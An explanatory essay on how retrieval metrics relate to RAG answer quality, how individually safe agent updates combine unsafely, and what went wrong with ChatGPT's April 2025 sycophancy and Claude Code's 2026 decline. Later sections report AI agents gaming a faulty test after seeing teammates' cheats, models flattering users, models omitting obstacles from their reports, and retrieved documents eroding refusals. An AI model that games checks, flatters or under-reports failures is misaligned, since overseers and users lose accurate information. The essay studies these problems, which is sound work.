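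$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{\text{rel}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

When relevance is graded 0 or 1, a relevant passage scores 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. Retriever A scores 2.13 points, the maximum for three passages, and retriever B scores 1.5.

Nugget coverage is the share of the needed facts, or nuggets, that appear somewhere in the returned passages. The last score, α-nDCG, gives less credit for lower-ranked passages, as NDCG does, but it counts nuggets and gives less credit for any that an earlier passage already supplied. In the table, each repeat of a nugget earns half as much as its previous appearance.

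Retriever A scores higher on both recall and NDCG, although its passages answer only one of the customer's three questions. Both metrics count each passage's relevance separately, which made sense when a person scanned a list of links and stopped at the first good one. A language model reads all the passages together, so a repeated fact adds nothing.

### Better rankings without better answers

In *Less is More for RAG*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the language model fixed, using the small Qwen2.5-7B, and varied how they ordered and filtered the passages it received. For each of 2,724 real search queries, a keyword search, BM25, fetched five passages. Four rerankers, models that reorder search results, then sorted the passages by relevance. Song and colleagues also tested two versions of their own method, which removes passages. They scored answers by F1, which measures their word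 overlap with a reference answer. Both scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Method | NDCG, one passage | Answer F1, one passage | NDCG, five passages | Answer F1, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 5.19 | 17.61 | 8.16 | 22.98 |
| BGE reranker | 9.04 | 21.72 | 9.96 | 23.12 |
| Cross-encoder reranker | 9.18 | 22.08 | 10.08 | 22.95 |
| Yes-or-no relevance question | 5.42 | 19.10 | 8.26 | 23.14 |
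| Query likelihood | 5.91 | 18.98 | 8.45 | 23.29 |
| Lenient pruning | 7.16 | 24.00 | 8.41 | 25.35 |
| Strict pruning | 4.17 | 26.10 | 4.64 | 26.75 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the methods in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The rank correlation between NDCG and answer quality, calculated from these averages, is 0.11 when the model receives one passage and −0.54 when it receives five. Song and colleagues conclude that better relevance ranking does not reliably improve answers, and that the relationship can reverse when the model receives several passages.

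The two pruning rows account for much of this. Without them, the correlation with one passage is 0.90, so among the ordinary methods better rankings went with better answers. With five passages it is −0.30, but the ordinary methods then all supply the same five passages in different orders, and their answer scores differ by at most 0.34 points. The negative correlation comes from ranking differences too small to matter. The experiment therefore shows that reordering passages achieves little when the model will read all of them, not that finding better passages makes answers worse.

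The success of pruning is harder to reconcile with NDCG, because strict pruning had the lowest NDCG and the best answers. Pruning measures how uncertain the language model is about each word of its answer, first without a passage and then with it, and discards any passage that does not reduce the uncertainty enough. Prompt lengths on the full set of 3,610 queries suggest why this worked. Each passage adds about 155 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and under strict pruning with room for one passage, the average prompt was so short that roughly seven in ten questions must have had no passage. The model presumably answered those from memory. Every method's NDCG was also very low, so most of the passages were useless according to the relevance labels. This model often answered better without a passage than with the one this search engine supplied.

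### Why a near miss can be worse than nothing

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how much harm an irrelevant passage can do. They gave a language model a question and a passage that did not contain the answer, and told it to abstain if the passage was no help. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model answers anyway:

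$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{abstain} \mid q, p)$$

Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and with a reranker, those in the top positions were even more distracting. The seven models tested, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, also tended to be misled by the same passages.

The likely cause is a selection effect. A retriever cannot check whether a passage applies to the customer's case, so it relies on signs such as matching words and a similar topic. Suppose the shop has a page giving customers 14 days to claim for damaged furniture. The page mentions damage, refunds and a number of days, so it ranks highly for the kettle question. The language model relies on many of the same signs, and it tells the customer she has 14 days. A page about gift cards would have done no harm, but the retriever would not have returned it. A reranker applies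 a stricter test of the same kind, so the irrelevant passages that pass look even more like answers.

Distracting passages lower accuracy even when the right passage is also in the prompt. On one set of questions, Llama-3.3-70B was right 81.1% of the time with the correct passage alone, 80.1% when Amiraz and colleagues added a weakly distracting passage, and 75.2% when they added a strongly distracting one. Across the seven models, strong distractors lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. Another language model wrote some of the distractors to be distracting, so the average retrieved passage probably does less harm.

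Reranking can still improve answers overall. Amiraz and colleagues scored only the irrelevant passages, but a reranker also moves relevant ones up. In *Rethinking the Reranker*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the net effect for three small language models on seven sets of questions. Adding a relevance reranker raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference in 20 of the 21 combinations. The average gains for the three models were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.9 points. These gains are modest, but the researchers were arguing that relevance is the wrong target for a reranker, so they had no reason to exaggerate them.

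Recall is particularly poor at detecting distraction because it doesn't penalise irrelevant text. *DotRAG* (Moore, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary vector search, which finds text with a similar meaning, with its own method, which searches a network of linked facts. On simple questions about films, vector search found 99.0% of the correct answers and DotRAG found 97.6%. But when GPT-4o-mini picked the answers out of the retrieved text, it named only 67.1% of them with vector search and 86.1% with DotRAG. Vector search had the higher recall in four of the seven settings and produced worse answers in all four. A retrieval score that also counted irrelevant results would have put DotRAG ahead every time. The problem was the choice of local metric, which the search team could have corrected without running the language model.

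### When coverage predicts the final report

The strongest evidence for local scores comes from longer answers. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) paired each of five text retrievers with one of two rerankers or none, making 15 retrieval stacks. They connected each stack to several pipelines that write reports with Llama-70B, and limited every pipeline to 50 documents. The global score was the share of nuggets that the report stated and supported with a correct citation.

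The pipelines searched in different ways. GPT-Researcher ran with either one query or three. Bullet List generated ten queries and extracted facts from the results. LangGraph searched, checked the results for gaps, and searched again. Across 19 requests for detailed reports based on foreign-language news, the correlations with report coverage were as follows.

| Pipeline | α-nDCG, topic by topic | Relevance NDCG, topic by topic | α-nDCG, stack averages | Relevance NDCG, stack averages |
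|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Bullet List | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| LangGraph | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Samuel and colleagues conclude that coverage scores reliably indicate a report's coverage, especially when retrieval and writing have the same goal. Topic by topic, coverage predicts the result much better than relevance does. On a second benchmark of shorter questions, where one good document often contains the whole answer, the gap was much smaller (0.44 against 0.35 with one query).

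The correlations weaken as the pipeline does more searching. If the first results omit the postage rule, a model that writes further queries can still find it. In GPT-Researcher with one query, replacing plain BM25 with a combination of three retrievers and a reranker raised report coverage from 44.9% to 61.1%. In Bullet List, the same replacement raised coverage from 57.0% to 59.7%, a gain 13.5 points smaller. More searching did not guarantee better reports, however, and LangGraph never covered more than 57.4% of the nuggets with any retrieval stack.

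One reason to read the high correlations cautiously is that the topic-by-topic figures pool topics of varying difficulty. If the news archive has plenty of material on a subject, every retriever finds more of it and every report covers more. This produces a positive correlation even if the choice of retriever makes no difference.

The stack averages avoid that problem because every stack faced the same topics, but they depend heavily on the weakest stacks. Without the four stacks with the lowest α-nDCG, the correlation for GPT-Researcher with one query falls from 0.81 to about −0.14. The stack with the highest α-nDCG came tenth out of 15 in report coverage. Eleven stacks with similar scores are too few to prove that the relationship disappears among good retrievers. Still, the published figures give much more support for using coverage to reject a bad retriever than for using it to choose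 between two good ones.

Samuel and colleagues also tested ten ways of retrieving videos for a model that writes articles about news events. Higher α-nDCG correlated with more accurate articles (0.65) but lower coverage (−0.58). They suggest that the model already had information about these events, all from 2015 to 2023, and used the videos mainly to verify it. They count this result as support for their general finding, but it contradicts the specific claim that better retrieval coverage predicts better coverage in the output. Whether the better retrievers improved this system depends on whether its owners care more about accuracy or coverage.

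### Predicting quality on new topics

A team that relies on a local score needs that score to work for questions the team hasn't seen. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, tested this with 11 retrieval systems from a public competition and 18 topics. They had GPT-4.1 judge whether each relevant passage contained evidence that helped answer the question, and calculated a version of NDCG that gave credit only to passages with such evidence. Gemma3-27B then wrote the answers.

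They first subtracted each topic's average, so that an easy topic could not create a false relationship. They then fitted a simple linear model to 17 topics, used it to predict answer quality on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. All 60 linear models they tried predicted worse than assuming that every system would do equally well. The evidence-aware score was no better than ordinary relevance.

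Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether the evidence-aware score would at least help a team choose a retriever, and found that it depended on the prompt. With a standard prompt, choosing by evidence instead of relevance changed the share of essential nuggets in the answers by −0.7 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to 5.0). With a prompt that asked for more distinct facts, it raised the share by 5.8 points (2.0 to 10.7). So a retriever team could adopt a better score and see no benefit until the prompt team changed its instructions.

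A further experiment replaced passages that lacked useful evidence with lower-ranked ones that had it. Human annotators confirmed that this filter tended to keep better passages than random removal did. The filter improved answers by 2.9 points over random removal when Qwen3-30B graded them, but by zero when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. The two graders agreed on whether the filter had helped or hurt for only 8 of the 18 topics. Some of the disagreement between studies of RAG may therefore come from errors in the global score rather than from the retrievers.

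### Why the studies disagree

Differences between tasks explain much of the conflict. A short factual question needs one good passage, and relevance ranking works reasonably well when the model receives only the top result. A report needs many facts, and a list of relevant passages can repeat one of them and omit the rest. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions on 2,255 questions that each need two to four facts from different news articles. The first ten passages contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. A team that counts a search as successful when it finds any relevant passage would report 82% success.

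The metrics also treat repetition differently. The evidence-aware score that Ghosh and colleagues used gives full credit to a passage that repeats information from an earlier one, whereas α-nDCG does not, so their negative result is not a direct test of nugget coverage. They also compared competition entries, which may have been closer in quality than the stacks that Samuel and colleagues built. With 18 topics, they could have missed a real but modest relationship.

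The number of passages the model receives determines whether reranking can change what it reads. If the model receives only the top passage, reranking can replace a bad one with a good one, but if it receives all five of five candidates, reranking can change only their order. Supplying more passages brings in more of the needed facts but also more distractions. In a trial with 50 questions, Banerjee and colleagues raised the number of passages from 4 to 200. The share of GPT-5's answers that were correct rose from 58% to 76%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported by their citations fell from 34% to 22%. The sample is small, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern.

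The evidence on how much the language model's strength matters is weaker, because no study varied it across all the other conditions. In the experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, larger models were somewhat less distractible, but the 70-billion-parameter model still lost 6 points. A stronger model may also be able to answer more public questions, such as trivia or old news, without retrieval, so the retriever would matter less for them. But it cannot have memorised refund rules that the shop wrote last month. Most of these studies used small models or models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the distraction effect in current systems is uncertain.

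A retrieval score can therefore stand in for a test of the whole only if it measures what the final answer needs, the model reads the retrieved passages directly without searching again, and the difference between the retrievers is large. The shop's search team could reasonably use nugget coverage to rule out a retriever that misses half the rules. The team's current score, the share of questions for which the right rule is among the first five passages, would be adequate for questions that depend on a single rule, but not for the customer who also asks about the deadline and the postage. If two retrievers differ by only a few points, the shop has to run both with its own model and prompt, and have people check a sample of the grades.

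## Can parts that are each safe make an unsafe system?

Suppose a bank's AI agent follows a rule that anyone in an authorised group may use any account on a list. One update to the agent adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the list. Bob can use the new account only after both updates, because the rule requires him to be in the group and the account to be on the list.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues call this a compositional safety failure, meaning unsafe behaviour that appears only when individually safe changes are active together. Here the unsafe behaviour comes entirely from the interaction between the two updates, so a reviewer who tests either one alone against the existing agent will find nothing wrong, however careful the test is.

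Neither update has to contain a mistake. If the bank wants Bob to use the account, the agent is working as intended. It has failed only if whoever added the account assumed Bob would never be in the group and didn't write that down. The packages at Carnegie Mellon also conflicted because of unwritten assumptions, but Bob's access produces no error.

### Testing updates in pairs

Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in agents that change their own harness. After a task, such an agent may save a note to its memory, revise its prompt, store a procedure as a reusable skill or acquire a new tool, and it keeps the change for later tasks. They generated these updates with published methods and made no malicious ones. The agent ran on the language model Qwen3-32B throughout.

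For each request, the researchers took two updates to different kinds of component and ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and still able to do the task. A counted pair failed if the agent did something unsafe with both updates active and the record of its actions showed that the behaviour depended on both. The researchers chose the pairs before looking at the joint results, so they could not favour the ones that failed.

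| Benchmark | Pairs tried | Pairs safe and useful alone | Unsafe together | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

They also tested updates in threes, including a triple only if each update and each pair within it was safe and useful. On AgentDojo, 15 of 138 triples failed, and on Agent Security Bench, 3 of 578 did. Testing every pair would not have revealed any of these 18 failures.

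The failure rates differ roughly tenfold, mostly because of how Zhang and colleagues built the tests. For AgentDojo, they wrote 60 versions of one request asking the agent to calculate a refund. They had one tool update, one memory update and nine prompt updates, and every pair combined the tool update with one of the other ten. The 157 counted pairs therefore cover at most ten combinations of updates, each tried on many versions of the request. One bad combination could in principle account for all 22 failures.

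For Agent Security Bench, the researchers used ten agents with different jobs, such as finance, law and medicine. Each agent produced its updates while working on one task, and the researchers then tested those updates on another. Many of the updates probably had little bearing on the new task, which gave them less chance to interact. The Agent-SafetyBench figure is based on only 11 pairs, so even if those pairs were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

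Chance may also have contributed. A language model can behave differently on two runs with the same input, and Zhang and colleagues report one verdict for each configuration. Suppose an agent misuses a new tool in 1.5% of runs, whether or not its memory has changed. Comparing one run of each configuration would then produce a failure rate of about 1.5% even if the two changes did not interact. The researchers checked the agent's actions, which makes this explanation less likely, but repeating the runs would be a stronger safeguard.

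The study shows that ordinary updates can combine badly, but Zhang and colleagues write that they were not trying to estimate how often this happens in deployed agents. Such an estimate would require several models and the real update histories of working agents. Some failures probably depend little on the model, since any agent that applies the bank's rule correctly will let Bob in. Others depend on judgement, such as whether the agent uses a powerful tool merely because it has one. A stronger model might avoid the tool where Qwen3-32B used it, or it might find more uses for it.

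The experiment also supports testing single changes. On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 pairs dropped out before the joint comparison because the original agent or one of the updates already fell short on safety or usefulness. Testing single changes removes many bad updates with little effort, but the remaining updates still need to be tested in combination.

### A proof with three capabilities

Bob's case has a simple logical form. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes an AI system by its capabilities and by rules stating which capabilities together produce another. If $A$ is the set of capabilities a component starts with, its closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ is everything it can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. Let $F$ be the set of forbidden capabilities. The component is safe if it can reach none of them:

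$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \varnothing$$

Now take three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, of which only $f$ is forbidden, and a single rule: anything with both $u_1$ and $u_2$ also gets $f$. In the bank, $u_1$ would be Bob's membership of the group, $u_2$ the account's place on the list, and $f$ Bob's use of the account. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

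The parts are each safe but unsafe together only because a rule needs capabilities from both. If every rule needed only one capability, any chain of rules would start from a capability that one part already had, so the combined system could reach only what at least one part could reach alone.

Spera calls this counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, since security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions add up to a harmful one. Spera also has a commercial interest in the subject, as a member of the company Minerva CQ with a provisional patent on the paper's methods for checking such systems. That interest doesn't affect the proof, which is short enough for anyone to verify. But the proof shows only that safe parts can make an unsafe system, not how often they do.

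Spera looked at how often AI agents encounter rules of this kind. In 42.6% of 900 records of agents using several tools, at least one step needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless. In Spera's example of a trip to Paris, the agent needs both a price and visa clearance before it can book a flight. The figure therefore measures how often the conditions for a compositional failure exist, and many systems that meet those conditions will never have a rule that leads to a forbidden capability.

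Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot fix the problem is true only while the rules stay fixed. If the bank required separate approval for every pairing of a person with an account, Bob would gain nothing from the two updates.

### Adding harmless documents to a safe model

Permissions are the easy case because an engineer can read the rule that connects them. A language model's behaviour may also shift when it receives new material, even if it is harmless. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often test the refusals by making such requests directly, with no retrieved documents in the prompt.

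In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without added text and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. An automatic judge decided which answers were unsafe. These are the results for five of the models, all now old.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents only | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
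| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Only 5.3% of the document sets contained anything unsafe, so about four in five of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed safe documents. Sometimes the model used a document for the opposite of its purpose, as when it drew on an article about countering climate change denial to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. In other cases it added harmful information from its own training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely covers requests to summarise sources, so the model treats a harmful question as an ordinary summarising task.

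Gemma-7B looks like an exception only because it was bad at using documents. It answered only 42.5% of harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2%. A model that often fails to answer will also fail to answer harmful questions, which will misleadingly improve its safety score.

When An and colleagues added documents to the prompt, they also changed its instruction. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, offer a way to separate the possible causes. They asked five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic but without the answer, and unrelated documents.

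All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents included the answer, and least often when the documents were unrelated. A longer prompt alone therefore does not make these models unsafe, and it seems that an instruction to work from documents does not either. Documents on the same topic clearly increased harmful answers from Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly increased them from Phi-4-14B. For the other three models, the rate was about the same as with no documents, or lower.

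In these results, safe documents make some safe models unsafe but not others, and a model's standalone safety score does not reliably predict which. An and colleagues had concluded that the safest model without retrieval would probably be the safest with it. Phi-4-14B fits that pattern, but Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe with documents on the topic. A shop that chose its model by standalone safety could have chosen badly. The exact rates are less certain than the ordering, because the three automatic judges agreed only moderately and each model went through the benchmark once.

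Whether a better retriever helps or hurts safety depends partly on what it can find. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that even one retrieved document weakened an agent's safety, and that raising retrieval recall from 16.8% to 49.7% neither restored it nor weakened it further. But in experiments by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Qwen-2.5-7B correctly answered 2.3% of the harmful questions when given unrelated documents, 17.3% when given documents on the topic and 82.9% when the answer was among them. If a company's collection contains dangerous information, a search team that improves its ranking score may also make that information easier to obtain.

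Memory works in a similar way, because an agent retrieves records of its past tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which harmless records turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The records mostly describe actions to take, so the agent picks up a procedure without the circumstances that made it safe. Lighting something, for example, may be fine in one household task and dangerous in another.

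Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A company may add an adapter for refund decisions and another for polite replies, or merge two fine-tuned models by combining their weights. None of these experiments tested such combinations. Zhang and colleagues kept the model fixed, and the two comparisons of models with and without documents used models as their makers released them. The closest evidence is an extreme case, Zephyr, which was one of An and colleagues' eleven models. This fine-tuned version of Mistral, with its alignment removed, gave unsafe answers to 38.5% of harmful questions when given no documents. That shows how unsafe a fine-tuned model can be, but not what happens when developers try to preserve the safety training.

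A safety score for the original model still doesn't show that the adapted one is safe, because the company no longer runs the model that was tested. The four-configuration design would suit this problem well. The company could test the original model, the model with each adapter alone, and the model with both, all on the same harmful requests.

### When agents see each other's work

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that agents that share work may also fail as a group, even when each model complies with its rules. They classified the risks but reported no experiments.

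*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a form of this with programming problems. One of the automatic tests for each problem was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents from writing code that merely satisfied the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the test as faulty.

Agents running on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then let them read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat marked as accepted. Anyone who had tested the agents one at a time would have judged them fairly reliable.

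This isn't quite a case of safe parts making an unsafe whole, because one teammate has already cheated, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted that cheat. The first cheats in teams without a planted one are closer to such a case. With an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, and Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty record when they didn't. The sentence accurately described the automatic check, and the ban on cheating was still in force, so a person reviewing the prompt would have had little reason to object.

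Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents, or 34%, cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. The reviewer kept almost all the cheats out of the accepted work, but a team that watched only its catch rate would not learn that a third of the agents were still breaking the rule.

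The 94% figure comes from one model on one kind of task. When the record contained one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also varied by problem. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' code, it rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A company can't estimate its own risk from these figures, but it can conclude that testing a single agent is a poor guide to how a team will behave, and that the test should include the messages and records the agents will see in use.

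### When the system is safer than its parts

In Spera's model, adding a capability never takes another away, so removing parts from a safe system always leaves a safe system. The model omits parts whose purpose is to stop things, which real systems contain. If the shop removes its safety filter, harmful replies it used to block will reach customers.

The filter's benefit depends on the model in front of it:

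$$P(\text{harm reaches customer}) = P(\text{model writes harmful reply}) \times P(\text{filter misses it} \mid \text{model wrote it})$$

If 2% of the model's replies are harmful and the filter misses a tenth of those, users see harmful replies 0.2% of the time, instead of 2% without the filter. But this holds only if the miss rate was measured on harmful replies from this model. The filter team's test set may contain crude insults that are easy to catch, while the model's typical fault is a polite reply containing dangerous advice.

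The three automatic judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* are filters of this sort, and one has a gap that its overall score doesn't reveal. On average, the three flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the answers. For questions about fraud and scams, two of them flagged 14.8% and 16.2%, but the third flagged only 0.2%. It checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, but not fraud. The same judge flagged more answers about explosives than either of the others. Filters with different strengths can therefore catch what others miss, which is why Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend using several where possible. A shop that replaced one filter with another based only on the overall rate could lose most of its protection against fraud.

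Some apparent safety in an assembled system is accidental. When given unrelated documents, the five models in that benchmark often declined dangerous requests because the documents did not contain the answer, not because the requests were dangerous. That protection disappears once the retriever finds a document that contains the answer.

Other agents can also make a system safer. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest agent had also posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. In another, the number of cheats among 80 agents fell from 61 with no warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But a safeguard can lose most of its effect when something else in the system changes. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

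Instructions in the harness can have a similar effect. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In two of OpenAI's tests, these models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This is the developer's own account of its product, but it describes a system that reports such obstacles more often than the model would alone.

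The improvement also depends on using the model together with Codex's instructions. A company that puts the same model into its own harness gets the tendency to omit obstacles without the instructions that reduce it. The same could happen inside Codex if somebody shortened the prompt to save money and checked only whether the agent still finished its tasks. An agent that doesn't mention a missing file may well appear to have finished, so the test would have to include tasks the agent can't complete and check whether it says so.

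## Why did tests of the whole miss the faults in ChatGPT in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their complete systems before release, which is the obvious way to catch harmful combinations that separate tests can miss. Even so, in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and in March and April 2026 Anthropic released three changes that made Claude Code, its coding agent, worse. Both companies published detailed diagnoses of their own faults, but outsiders can check only parts of them.

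### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates the model behind ChatGPT by testing many small training changes separately, merging them into one model, and then evaluating that model for release. The April update to GPT-4o included changes to how the model used feedback from users, memory and fresher data.

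The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

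OpenAI's explanation concerns reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

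An example with invented numbers shows how such a combination could work. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and a candid reply scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal. Adding user ratings shifts the scores by 0.15 towards the flattering reply, and a second new change shifts them by 0.10. With either change alone, the candid reply still leads, by 0.05 or 0.10, so engineers who tested each change separately would have seen no flattery. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, and training pushes the model towards it.

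But if user ratings had favoured flattery by 0.25, that change would have been enough without any interaction. The published evidence doesn't settle whether one change was enough or several interacted. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI wrote that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have tipped the balance when combined. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the teams who investigated found a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares models trained with and without each change. The tests on which the changes looked beneficial did not measure sycophancy, so the rating signal could have been harmful by itself without anyone noticing.

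### Why the flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI evaluated the combined model in four main ways before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
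| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users liked the new version |
| Expert checks | Long hands-on conversations with the model | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

None of the formal evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

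The A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups of users, had a more basic weakness. It covered the whole product under real conditions, but it couldn't distinguish a more helpful assistant from a more flattering one. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts the ratings again. The test also tracked usage, and four employees told the Times that users of the new version were more likely to come back daily, but people may also come back because they enjoy being flattered.

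The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, though accounts differ on how close. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model validated users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If so, the testers had explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem.

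OpenAI released the model anyway because the measurable results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. But one correct warning doesn't show that testers' instincts are reliable. Lambert (*Sycophancy and the art of the model*, 2025) observes that models that feel odd are common in AI development, and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. A company that blocked every such model might block many good ones. Still, the testers' unease was at least a reason to delay this update, which was not urgent, and to write prompts that tested directly for flattery.

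Lambert also argues that OpenAI's evaluations had not kept up with the growing complexity of its training. He says memory is a particular difficulty. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. To test for this, a company has to invent users with different histories, and it can't cover every kind of person who uses ChatGPT.

Comparing each update with the one before it would not have been a full safeguard either, because a test of the April model against the March one would have missed any flattery already in the March version. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI added the rating signal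 only in April, so the signal can't explain the earlier flattery.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A year later, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and related settings; the underlying models had not changed.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Purpose |
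|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper resumption |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter replies |

According to these dates, only the first two changes overlapped, for about twelve days, and the length limit arrived after Anthropic had dealt with both, so there can't have been a three-way interaction. The changes looked like one general decline because they affected different people at different times. Users who had manually chosen high effort avoided the first change, and those who never left a session idle avoided the second. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish the reports from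 normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

Users had evidence from session logs as well as their own impressions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before acting to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit the first two changes, though an audit of logs can't show which was responsible.

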